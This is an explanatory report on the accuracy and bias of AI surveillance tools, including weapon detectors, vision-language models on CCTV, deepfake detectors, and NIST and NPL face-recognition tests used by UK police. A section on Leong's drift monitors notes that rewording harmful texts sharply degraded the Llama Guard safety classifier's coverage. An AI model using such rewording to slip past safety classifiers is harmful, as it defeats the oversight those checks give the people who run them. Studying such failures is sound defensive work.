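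A vendor's own test may not reveal this. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector whose developers used mosaic augmentation, which stitches several training pictures into one, and added pictures without weapons to reduce false alarms. On 2,191 held-out pictures, the detector had a precision of 94.3 per cent and a recall of 90.2 per cent, almost the same as during development. The developers took this as confirmation that it generalises well. The result shows that the detector had not just memorised its training pictures, but the test pictures came from the developers' own data, so they could contain the same coincidental patterns. About four in five contained a weapon, which makes high precision much easier to reach than in a school corridor, where weapons are rare.

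Synthetic images could supply scenes that are too rare or dangerous to film. However, image generators leave faint, regular traces in their output, and some deepfake detectors work by finding them. If a developer generates all the pictures of gunmen and uses real photographs for everything else, a classifier could learn to recognise these traces instead of the gun. Generating harmless scenes with the same tool would remove that shortcut, but the classifier would still need testing on real footage because generated scenes may differ from real ones in other ways.

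Researchers are avoiding these problems by collecting more real footage. *Thinking with Cameras* (2026) introduces CCTV-Anomaly, a collection of 14,133 surveillance videos in ten event categories, totaling 234 hours. UCF-Crime, the older standard collection, has 1,900 videos totaling 128 hours. The clips in CCTV-Anomaly are therefore much shorter on average, but they cover many more incidents. Because it draws partly on existing public collections, anyone who trains a model on it needs to check that later tests on outside data do not include the same videos.

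Recognizing faces in surveillance footage takes more than extra training examples. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) notes that large face collections consist mostly of good photographs, while surveillance collections are smaller and have fewer pixels between the eyes. The paper adds a small correction module to a face recognition network. A separate program estimates the quality of each face image and makes the correction stronger for poorer images. This improved results on two collections of low-quality faces, TinyFace and SurvFace, and kept the network competitive on good photographs. The correction can help the network make better use of what a poor image contains, but it can't recover features the camera didn't record.

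### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining a model on a very large dataset before adapting it to its task has helped much more than the special methods that DomainBed tested. The best-known demonstration is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. In 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, a conventional network with the same 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3 per cent and ResNet-101 scored 32.6 per cent.

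Li and colleagues question what such gains mean. CLIP may have learned to cope with unfamiliar pictures, or its training data may have been so broad that few test pictures were unfamiliar. The explanation hardly matters to a customer whose cameras produce ordinary-looking pictures, but it does matter for an infrared camera on a depot ceiling, whose pictures probably look like few pictures on the web.

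Classifiers are still vulnerable to image noise. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy fell visibly under Gaussian noise starting at the third of ImageNet-C's five severity levels, and under shot noise starting at the fourth. Shot noise is the grain that appears when little light reaches the sensor, so it is common in night-time footage.

The choice of network also affects how much accuracy a classifier loses on images from a new source. In the aerial-photograph experiment by Almansour and Tonguz, a vision transformer called ViT-B/16 lost the least accuracy on the outside collections, and the smaller ResNet-18 lost the most. Both had been pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining alone does not explain the difference.

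KnifeHunter, which UK police forces use to identify recovered knives, is also less accurate on harder photographs. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) describes how an officer uploads a photograph and the software ranks the pictures in a catalogue of 543 kinds of knife by similarity. The researchers measured its mean average precision, which reaches 100 per cent when every picture of the right knife ranks ahead of all the others. It scored 86.5 per cent on 443 moderately difficult photographs, but 65.3 per cent on 150 hard ones, many of them from investigations, with knives partly hidden, badly lit or at unusual angles.

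Adding 125,000 distracting pictures to the catalogue lowered the score by only 0.8 points on the moderate photographs and 1.9 on the hard ones. With those pictures included, replacing the system's older core network with a newer one, EVA02-Base, raised the score on hard photographs by 12.4 points. The researchers' method for combining the network's features scored 5.5 points higher than the weakest alternative. Even with both improvements, the score on hard photographs was more than 20 points below the score on moderate ones. Nobody has measured how often the system's top match is right in police use.

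### Vision-language models on surveillance footage

A vision-language model learns from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. A user can ask it whether anyone in a frame is holding a gun without first collecting thousands of examples and training a detector, which makes these models attractive for detecting rare events.

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four small, openly available models, all several generations behind the current ones. They took one frame a second from the crime videos in UCF-Crime and asked each model a yes-or-no question about the crime in the video's label. They also checked 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by eye to see whether the crime was visible. As a control, they asked the models about all 13 crime categories in 50 videos of ordinary scenes.

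| Model | Flagged, crime visible | Flagged, crime not visible, same videos | Flagged, ordinary videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

The models differed mostly in how readily they answered yes. InstructBLIP found nearly every crime because it flagged nearly everything. No model flagged frames with a visible crime at a rate more than 24 percentage points above its rate for the other frames in the same videos. All four did better on ordinary footage, probably because the moments before and after a robbery look more like a robbery than an empty street does. Even Qwen2.5-VL's false alarm rate of 0.07 per cent would mean two or three wrongly flagged frames an hour per camera for each type of crime the user asks about.

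Cavasin and colleagues designed the system to sort recorded footage for a human reviewer, who may need only one good frame per incident. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 67 per cent of the crime videos, but in only 23 per cent of the shooting videos, the weakest category for every model. Further training on CCTV footage can improve small models like these. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) judged their retrained models dependable at classifying short clips in their own tests.

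Newer models can describe events in a recording as well as answer yes-or-no questions. Mustafa and Husain tested three models released in 2026 and their own system on 27 recordings, totalling 118 minutes, from UK police body-worn cameras. Each had to list events such as handcuffing or Taser use, with times, and transcribe the speech. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 score of 60.6 for events, and the researchers' system reached 63.1. The recordings did not support 14.2 per cent of the events Gemini reported. For the other systems, this share ranged from 13.6 to 29.5 per cent. Gemini also attributed 31 per cent of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, such as an officer instead of a member of the public. In recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, Gemini's F1 score for events fell to 44.9.

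Another AI model checked which events the footage supported, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 events. The recordings were mostly news releases of serious incidents, so the results don't measure the error rate in routine police work. The results could also be too favourable, because the recordings or news reports about them may have been in the models' training data.

Some errors arise before the model receives the image. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested seven current models and found that the online services shrink or reject large images. A car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000-by-6,000-pixel drone photograph is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photograph. A gun in the corner of a high-resolution camera image could shrink the same way.

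The researchers asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They sent each photograph whole, and then as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. Tiling raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 72.4 to 83.5 per cent correct, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 68.1 to 80.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 50.7 to 83.7 per cent, mainly because tiling avoided rejections. Claude and Gemini gained less on the questions about monitoring images, at 2 to 11 points. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting, so these aren't their best possible scores. With tiling, current mid-priced models answer about four in five such questions correctly, which is useful for searching footage but too unreliable for raising alarms without a check.

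General vision-language models are much worse than specialised face recognition software at matching faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, found that openly available models lagged behind such software when high precision was needed. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. It was 23 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 34 per cent for Qwen2-VL-2B, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

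One model in that study produced only two different similarity scores. Only four of the nine models gave scores fine-grained enough to set a threshold at one false match in 1,000 comparisons, and searching millions of custody pictures requires a rate many thousands of times lower. The models named here are small, so larger ones may do better, but a good score on general questions about pictures is no evidence that a model can search a police gallery.

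### When an old threshold stops working

Even better models need a threshold, and a threshold can go out of date even if the software stays the same, a problem called calibration drift. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) measured it in twelve deepfake detectors, which try to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. The detectors were run on 9,115 real smartphone photographs, so every picture flagged as fake was a false positive.

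They set each detector's threshold where it wrongly flagged the same share of real pictures as it missed of the fakes. They did this once with fakes from an older kind of image generator, and once with a 2026 collection of modern fakes. With the older fakes, five detectors looked safe:

| Detector | Real photos flagged, threshold set on old fakes | Real photos flagged, threshold set on modern fakes |
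|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| IAPL | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| Effort | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| CLIP-RB | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| CNNDetection | 10.5% | 17.4% |

The photographs and the detectors were the same in both columns. UnivFD scored the old fakes high and real photographs low, so a threshold between them produced few errors. It scored modern fakes much more like real photographs, so a threshold low enough to catch them also flagged many real photographs. Keeping the old threshold would have preserved the low false positive rate, but UnivFD would have caught almost no modern fakes.

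No threshold solved the problem. The researchers measured how often each detector scored a randomly chosen modern fake above a randomly chosen real picture, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. The best detector did so 62.4 per cent of the time, and five did worse than guessing. With thresholds that flagged 5 per cent of the real pictures in the modern collection, no detector caught more than 13.5 per cent of the fakes.

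The researchers wanted to test whether the image processing in modern phones makes real photographs look artificial. Only two of the twelve detectors flagged more photographs from phones with heavier processing, and four flagged fewer. The collection cannot settle the question for today's phones, because almost none of its pictures come from models released after 2020.

The study concerns deepfake detectors, so it applies to surveillance only by analogy. A weapon detector could drift in the same way if it gave low scores to new kinds of weapon or new ways of carrying them. Its operator would see no increase in false alarms and might conclude that the old threshold still worked. To check whether it did, the operator would have to test the detector on recent examples of what it is supposed to catch.

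Newer models can improve detection without fixing calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the chance of being right. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better than the average young adult on a set of 210 face portraits in July 2026, but they had not overtaken people in calibration. A threshold on a model's stated confidence works reliably only if the model is well calibrated.

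### Monitors and abstention

If training cannot cover every condition, a second program can watch for changes and warn the operator. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested such a monitor on four classifiers that screen text for harmful requests. Like the deepfake study, this one applies to cameras only by analogy, but the monitor uses only the classifier's scores, so the same method could run on a weapon detector.

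The monitor stores a reference set of scores from normal operation and compares it with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. For every possible score *s*, it calculates the share of scores at or below *s* in each set. Its test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any *s*. If 90 per cent of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60 per cent of the recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.3. Leong set the alarm level by running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless text and choosing a value that the statistic rarely exceeded.

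In each of 800 runs, the classifier received 500 harmless texts followed by 300 of a different kind, mostly harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in every run. In 86.8 per cent of runs, it did so only after the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 texts after the change. The test shows that the monitor can detect a large, deliberate change in the scores, but does not show that it can detect a fall in accuracy.

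False alarms occurred in 2.0 to 9.5 per cent of the harmless streams, depending on the classifier. Each stream had 500 texts, and a camera sampled once a second produces 500 frames in just over eight minutes. If the same rates applied, each camera would raise a false alarm about the state of its footage once every 1.5 to 7 hours.

When Leong replaced the uniform harmless text for one classifier with a mixture that included computer code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Resetting the alarm level using the mixed text reduced the rate to 2.6 per cent. The equivalent for a school camera would be to set its alarm level using reference footage that includes sports days, rehearsals and fancy dress.

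The single-image methods that Almansour and Tonguz tested would raise far more false alarms. When set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar aerial photographs, they also flagged 83 to 88 per cent of the familiar ones. An alarm also needs a planned response. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy, drawn up as part of deployment, that specifies what to do immediately, how to assess the effect of the change and how to correct it.

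One possible response is for the software to abstain and leave the decision to a person. Leong tested a version of this called conformal prediction. It uses past cases with known answers to work out which labels are plausible for a new case, aiming to include the correct label 90 per cent of the time. It abstains unless exactly one label is plausible. After an alarm, it gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, much like the importance weighting described earlier.

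For three of the four classifiers, the reweighting did nothing and gave no warning that it had failed. The program that estimated the weights could separate old texts from new ones perfectly, so it treated every old text as equally irrelevant and gave them all the minimum weight. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, the correct label was among the plausible ones in 89 per cent of cases before the harmful texts were reworded and in about 18 per cent afterwards. Reweighting raised the share only to 19 per cent. On another set of harmful texts, compressing the text representations before estimating the weights raised it from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent. Leong did not measure how often the software would then abstain, so the extra work for human reviewers is unknown.

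Abstaining too often can also make a detector useless. With one wording of the question, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80 per cent of the frames that Cavasin and colleagues had checked by eye. It wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the frames without a visible crime, compared with an average of 18 per cent across all the wordings. But it found only 17 per cent of the frames with a visible crime, compared with an average of 41 per cent.

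Abstention is more useful when the software can then examine the image again. Vohra and Xu studied questions that a model failed to answer correctly from the whole photograph but answered correctly from tiles of it, probably because shrinking the whole photograph had removed the detail. Claude and Gemini each answered that they could not tell in about half of these cases. In the rest, Claude usually stated low confidence. Claude gave a confident wrong answer in only 5 to 9 per cent of these cases, compared with 43 to 48 per cent for Gemini.

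With Claude, the researchers could therefore send the whole photograph first and the tiles only after an unsure reply. This came within 1.4 percentage points of the accuracy of tiling every photograph, using 62 to 70 per cent as much image data. With Gemini, the same procedure lost 2.7 to 3.7 points, because Gemini gave many of its wrong answers without expressing uncertainty. Tiling also works only if the original photograph contains the missing detail, so it cannot help when the camera itself recorded a face 14 pixels wide.

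## Laboratory tests of face recognition

Most of the experiments described so far used research or general-purpose models. The main evidence on the products that police forces buy comes from two public laboratories, NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain. Both run vendors' software on photographs of people whose identities they already know.

### How NIST tests face recognition

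Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it never releases, so developers can't tune their software to them. Grother explains that the service is free and that developers don't have to reveal how their algorithms work. However, taking part is voluntary, and the version a company submits may not be the one its customers use. Cognitec's marketing manager told Biometric Update that, in accuracy and bias, the company's latest NIST entry was somewhere between the algorithm in the Police National Database and the one in its current product.

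NIST runs two main tests. In verification, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. In identification, it searches a gallery of photographs for a match to a given face. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people as its main dataset for searches.

In the simplest searches, the software looks for one mugshot among others. In 2021 NIST added two harder sets of photographs, one from airport immigration lanes ("visa-border") and one from kiosks for registered travellers ("visa-kiosk"). The software looks for matches to these photographs in a gallery of formal portraits.

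### How far errors have fallen

Between 2020 and 2025, the error rate in mugshot searches fell by a factor of five, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which analysed NIST's results. The error rate in verification fell by a factor of three. NIST's long-run trend is a halving about every two years, or a factor of 5.7 over five years, so mugshot search has roughly kept to the trend and verification has fallen behind it. With 1.6 million mugshots in the gallery, the best algorithm in 2025 missed about one in 2,000 of the people enrolled. At the same threshold, about one in 300 searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a match.

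Grother illustrates the change with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave them a score that about 48 per cent of pairs of strangers would also reach, so it was worthless as evidence of a match. An NEC algorithm from the same year gave a score that one pair of strangers in 500 would reach, which was still too weak. Recent algorithms from Idemia and Paravision gave scores that fewer than one pair in two million would reach.

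Vendors' algorithms are still improving. Idemia's entry scored 99.88 per cent on a gallery of 12 million mugshots in early 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one of 12 million people, and that its errors on visa-border photographs had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. The announcement doesn't give the error rates themselves.

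Accuracy drops quickly when the photographs get worse. The Federation of American Scientists compared the best mugshot-search system's results on mugshots and kiosk photographs. Its miss rate was roughly one in 30 on kiosk photographs, about 18 times the rate of one in 500 on mugshots. (This baseline differs from the one in 2,000 given above, so the two results should not be combined.) The Federation calls an increase of this size fairly typical. If errors halve every two years, it cancels more than eight years of progress. Yet people at a kiosk stand close to the camera and want it to recognise them, which is seldom true of people on CCTV.

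Old photographs also cause misses, particularly when they show people as children. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview algorithm, searching a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs, missed 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose gallery picture had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Other algorithms did much better.

Even when the software ranks the right person first, the match score may be too low to use. In NIST (2019), this often happened with at least 5 per cent of images. The scores were so low that they could not separate true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide.

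### False positives by sex, age and origin

In 2019 NIST published a study of demographic differentials, which are differences in error rates between groups defined by ethnicity, sex or age. The study tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs (*NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences in Face Recognition Algorithms*). NIST found differentials in most of the algorithms. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reproduces the findings for searches of 1.6 million American mugshots. In these searches, false positives were more common for African American women, though not with every algorithm, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

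In its current method, described in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets a single threshold for each algorithm, at which 3 in 100,000 pairs of strangers match overall. It then compares good frontal portraits of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth, and calculates a false match rate for each of 50 such groups.

False positive rates differ widely between demographic groups. The top-performing algorithm in March 2025 falsely matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. The Federation of American Scientists puts the ratio at 358. Comparing the best and worst of 50 groups gives an extreme result, partly because rates for narrow groups are noisy, so comparisons of broader groups are more reliable. Across the ten best algorithms, the average false positive rate was about 23 times higher for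 West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. Miss rates differed much less between groups.

The software mostly confuses people with others from the same part of the world. Grother shows this for an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics, using men aged 20 to 35. At a fixed threshold, the algorithm falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of Polish men, compared with one in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men. For pairs of one Polish and one Ghanaian man, the rate was one in a million, the lowest value on the chart's scale.

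These differences can produce frequent errors in a gallery search. In Grother's slides, one search algorithm was set to a threshold with a nominal false positive rate of one in 500. About one in 16 searches for East Asian women wrongly returned another East Asian woman. The equivalent rate for Eastern European men was about one in 1,300.

Some of the measured gap may come from the photographs. The Federation points out that cameras and lighting differ between countries, and that NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race. Labelling errors, like the duplicate identities in the mugshot records described earlier, may also be more common in some countries.

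### Whether vendors have narrowed the gap

As algorithms improve, false positives become rarer for everyone, so the absolute difference between groups shrinks, but the ratio between their error rates may not. If the rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent for men and from 4 to 2 per cent for women, the difference halves but the rate for women is still twice the rate for men. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the ratio still matters because error rates rise steeply on poor photographs, so a ratio that looks harmless at one error in a million could mean many wrongful matches in criminal investigations. This assumes the ratio stays at least as high on poor photographs, and the Federation says there is only some evidence that it does.

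To see whether vendors had reduced these ratios, the Federation took the 20 algorithms with the best overall performance, from 12 companies. Eight of the companies had submitted at least four versions to NIST. For each of the eight, the Federation calculated how a version's date correlated with three ratios: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and over-65s to people aged 20 to 35. All three ratios had fallen over time at Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing, and all three had risen at Sensetime. The other companies had mixed results.

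These correlations measure how consistently a ratio moved in one direction, not how far, and some may be based on only four or five versions. They still show that accurate software need not have a large ratio, because some of the most accurate vendors reduced theirs. According to Biometric Update, Cognitec's false match rate for its worst-affected group, West African women over 65, fell from 1.9 per cent in 2018 to 0.5 per cent in 2024. The 2024 rate is still more than 150 times the overall false match rate NIST uses to set the threshold.

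Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, disputes the size of the gap. He told the Federation in a personal communication that in practice his company finds a difference of about 1.5 times between racial groups. The Federation gives no data for this figure, and Klare's company would benefit from a low one. But ratios of 1.5 and 23 could both be correct, because the ratio depends on the algorithm, the people compared and the threshold.

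A modest difference between two groups' scores can produce a large difference in their false match rates. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers in one group follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations above the average. About one pair in 32,000 will exceed it, which is close to the rate NIST uses. If another group's curve has the same shape but lies 0.8 standard deviations higher, about one pair in 1,500 will exceed the same threshold, or 22 times as many. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would produce 1.5 times as many.

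The threshold matters just as much. With the larger shift and a threshold only two standard deviations above the first group's average, the false match rates would be 2.3 and 11.5 per cent, a ratio of five. A strict threshold tends to produce fewer false matches but a larger ratio between groups, so a ratio quoted by a vendor is incomplete without the threshold.

### The software behind the Police National Database

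For its October 2025 report on version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, the National Physical Laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It took custody-style pictures of them, photographed them with a phone and a camera, and asked them for selfies. To make a realistic gallery, it added about 180,000 Metropolitan Police custody pictures, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran the searches mentioned earlier, 3,513 for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

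The table gives the true positive identification rate (TPIR) for everyone and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for everyone and for several groups.

| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
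| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the gallery falsely matched her to someone else, while white volunteers of either sex almost never had a false match. The false match rate for Black volunteers was about 140 times the rate for white volunteers at this threshold, but only 4.4 times at 0.70, as the bell-curve model predicts. A police force that lowered the threshold would reduce this ratio but get far more false matches in every group.

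The ratio at 0.80 is very imprecise. The white rate of 0.04 per cent has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, as expected if a single white volunteer had accounted for all the false matches in that group. One more such match would have halved the ratio. Even so, chance could not plausibly explain the gap between the white rate and the 9.9 per cent rate for Black women, which has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

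At a setting of 0.90, nobody had a false match, but the software missed some groups more often than others. It found 97.9 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91.3 per cent of white volunteers and 86.9 per cent of Black volunteers. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0 per cent, although the difference between them and Black women, who had the most false matches at another setting, fell just short of statistical significance.

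The NPL found fewer false positives among older people, whereas NIST found more among people over 65. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate in the NPL's test was 0.1 per cent for volunteers aged 42 and over and 5.2 per cent for those aged 21 to 29. Much of the difference between the NPL's and NIST's results is probably due to the gallery. NIST compares people with others of their own age, but the NPL's gallery had the same mix of ages as custody pictures. Only a quarter of its pictures showed people over 40, so older volunteers had fewer people of their own age to be confused with.

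In a retrospective search, a false match harms the person the software returns from the gallery rather than the unknown person in the probe image, because the person returned may become a suspect. Who is wrongly returned depends on both the algorithm and whom the police search for. When the NPL weighted its six groups equally at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 per cent of the people wrongly ranked first and white men 4 per cent. When it weighted the searches by arrest numbers instead, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent and white men's rose to 29 per cent.

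The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) concluded that the mix of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. That is true of the raw shares, but the weighted result still contains a large disparity. In the arrest figures the NPL used, white men account for 69 per cent of arrests and Black women for 1 per cent. Black women's share of the wrong candidates was about nine times their share of arrests, while white men's share of the wrong candidates was less than half their share of arrests.

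### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Officials knew of the problem well before the NPL published these results. Wilding and Boffey traced its history through police documents in their December 2025 investigation, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office updated the database's search algorithm in 2021. In its tests the next year, the new algorithm produced seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but also more false positives for women than for men, and results differed between ethnic groups.

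In September 2024 police chiefs learned from an NPL review commissioned by the Home Office that wrong matches were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the next month because forces complained of getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. In its documents, the council described this as a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

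The fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. As a rough comparison, the NPL's test used good photographs and lost only about 8 per cent of the true matches, even at a threshold of 0.90. A loss of three-quarters means that police search images score much lower than the laboratory's, or that many of the possible matches were false, or both. To find out which, the council would have had to follow up a sample of the lost matches.

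The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use after the reversal, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table is closest to current practice. As of November 2025, the documents recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The number of people the police had questioned after a false match is unknown.

The data protection regulator had not heard about the bias either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She asked the Home Office to clarify the matter urgently.

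### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office had already bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers, photographs and custody pictures. This time, at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the software found every volunteer who was in the gallery and returned nobody for those who were not.

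A threshold could separate true matches from strangers without errors because their scores did not overlap. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981, and the highest for a stranger was 3,051. With Cognitec's software the two ranges overlapped, so every threshold produced either false matches or misses.

The NPL also tested settings outside this range, because error rates cannot differ between groups when there are no errors. Idemia's results at a threshold of 2,212 are the most comparable with Cognitec's at 0.80, because their overall false positive rates are similar.

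| FPIR | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Idemia's errors are spread much more evenly. The ratio between the error rates for Black and white volunteers is 1.6, close to the 1.5 that Klare described. Black women still have the highest rate, but the NPL found none of the differences at this setting statistically significant. The test included only 60 Black women, so it could have missed a moderate real difference.

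The Home Office's statement to Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm had "no statistically significant bias" is true for the best range of thresholds but not for every setting the NPL tried. At a stricter threshold, where the software found 95 per cent of people overall, it found 97.4 per cent of Asian volunteers, 95.2 per cent of white ones and 92.5 per cent of Black ones. The rate for Black women was 90.2 per cent, a statistically significant shortfall compared with Black men. At a looser threshold, with an overall false positive rate of 5 per cent, people under 42 had significantly more false matches than older people.

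The NPL published both reports together, but they cover software of different generations. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020, and the NPL did not test its newer versions. The comparison therefore shows how much the police could gain by replacing old software, but it does not show that Idemia's current product is better than Cognitec's. The Home Office planned to start testing the Idemia algorithm in early 2026 and expected it to be in use that year.

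Other police forces have kept old versions of face recognition algorithms for years. According to Biometric Update, police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and used it until 2025 without ever updating it.

### Where the differences come from

The two NPL tests used the same volunteers, photographs and gallery pictures, so lighting, hairstyles and the make-up of the gallery were practically identical. At similar overall error rates, Cognitec's product had an error rate for Black volunteers about 140 times that for white volunteers, while the ratio for the other product was 1.6. Most of the gap in Cognitec's results must therefore have come from how its algorithm processed the pictures.

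Training data is the most likely reason that false positives are more common for some groups. A network trained on few faces from one group may not learn the features that distinguish its members, so it gives pairs of strangers from that group higher similarity scores. NIST lists under-representation as a possible cause of false positives and stresses that they occur even in excellent photographs. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. Appearance alone cannot explain that result, because both sets of algorithms were tested on the same faces. After the 2018 study *Gender Shades* found high error rates for darker-skinned women in software that guesses a person's gender, Microsoft improved its version by balancing the training data.

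Early face collections were far from balanced. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, which researchers assembled from news photographs, 77.5 per cent of the pictures showed men. BUPT-Balancedface contains as many Asian, Indian and African faces as white ones, but researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. The Federation also describes experiments in which balanced training data did not produce equal accuracy, and some in which less balanced data gave fairer results. Vendors rarely publish their training data, so nobody outside Cognitec or Idemia can check whether the data explains the difference between their products.

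Lighting and camera position mainly cause misses. According to NIST, too little light hides detail in dark skin and too much washes out pale skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle. A camera operator can correct these problems without changing the algorithm. Hair may also contribute, because long hair can cover part of the face and a man who shaves off an unusual beard becomes harder to recognise. These effects are difficult to measure separately because fashions in hair and beards differ between the groups that testers compare.

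The gap in false positives between groups can be wider when software searches a gallery than when it compares two photographs. NIST warns that this happens with algorithms that compare the probe with each gallery picture separately, if both the gallery and the people searched for include the affected group.

### From the test gallery to 19 million pictures

The NPL balanced its gallery so that it could compare groups fairly, but the Police National Database is unbalanced and much larger. We can roughly estimate how much this could matter by assuming that the database's 19 million pictures have the same mix of people as the arrest figures, that people are confused only with others of their own sex and ethnic group, and that false matches increase with the number of such people in the gallery.

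| Group | Pictures in NPL gallery | Assumed pictures in the database | FPIR in test at 0.80 | Estimated FPIR in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 30,000 | 190,000 | 9.9% | 49% |
| Black men | 30,000 | 1.6 million | 0.4% | 20% |
| White women | 30,000 | 2.5 million | 0.1% | 8% |

On these assumptions, the ratio of Black women's false match rate to white women's falls from about 100 to six, because the database contains many more white women to be confused with. False matches also become common in all three groups. The estimate for white women is especially weak because it is based on what was probably one volunteer's false match. The calculation leaves out white men because the test recorded no false matches for them. It does not measure the real system, but it shows that neither the ratio nor the error rates in the NPL's table apply to the database.

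Idemia's perfect range of thresholds may not hold for a larger gallery either. At a threshold of 2,343, 1 per cent of searches for people who were not in the gallery of 180,000 pictures still returned a match. If the number of false matches grew in proportion to the gallery, about 65 per cent of such searches would return one from a gallery of 19 million. The best threshold would then be higher, and the scores of true and false matches might overlap. Idemia's algorithms have accurately searched NIST's gallery of 12 million mugshots, which is encouraging, but the probe images in those searches were also mugshots.

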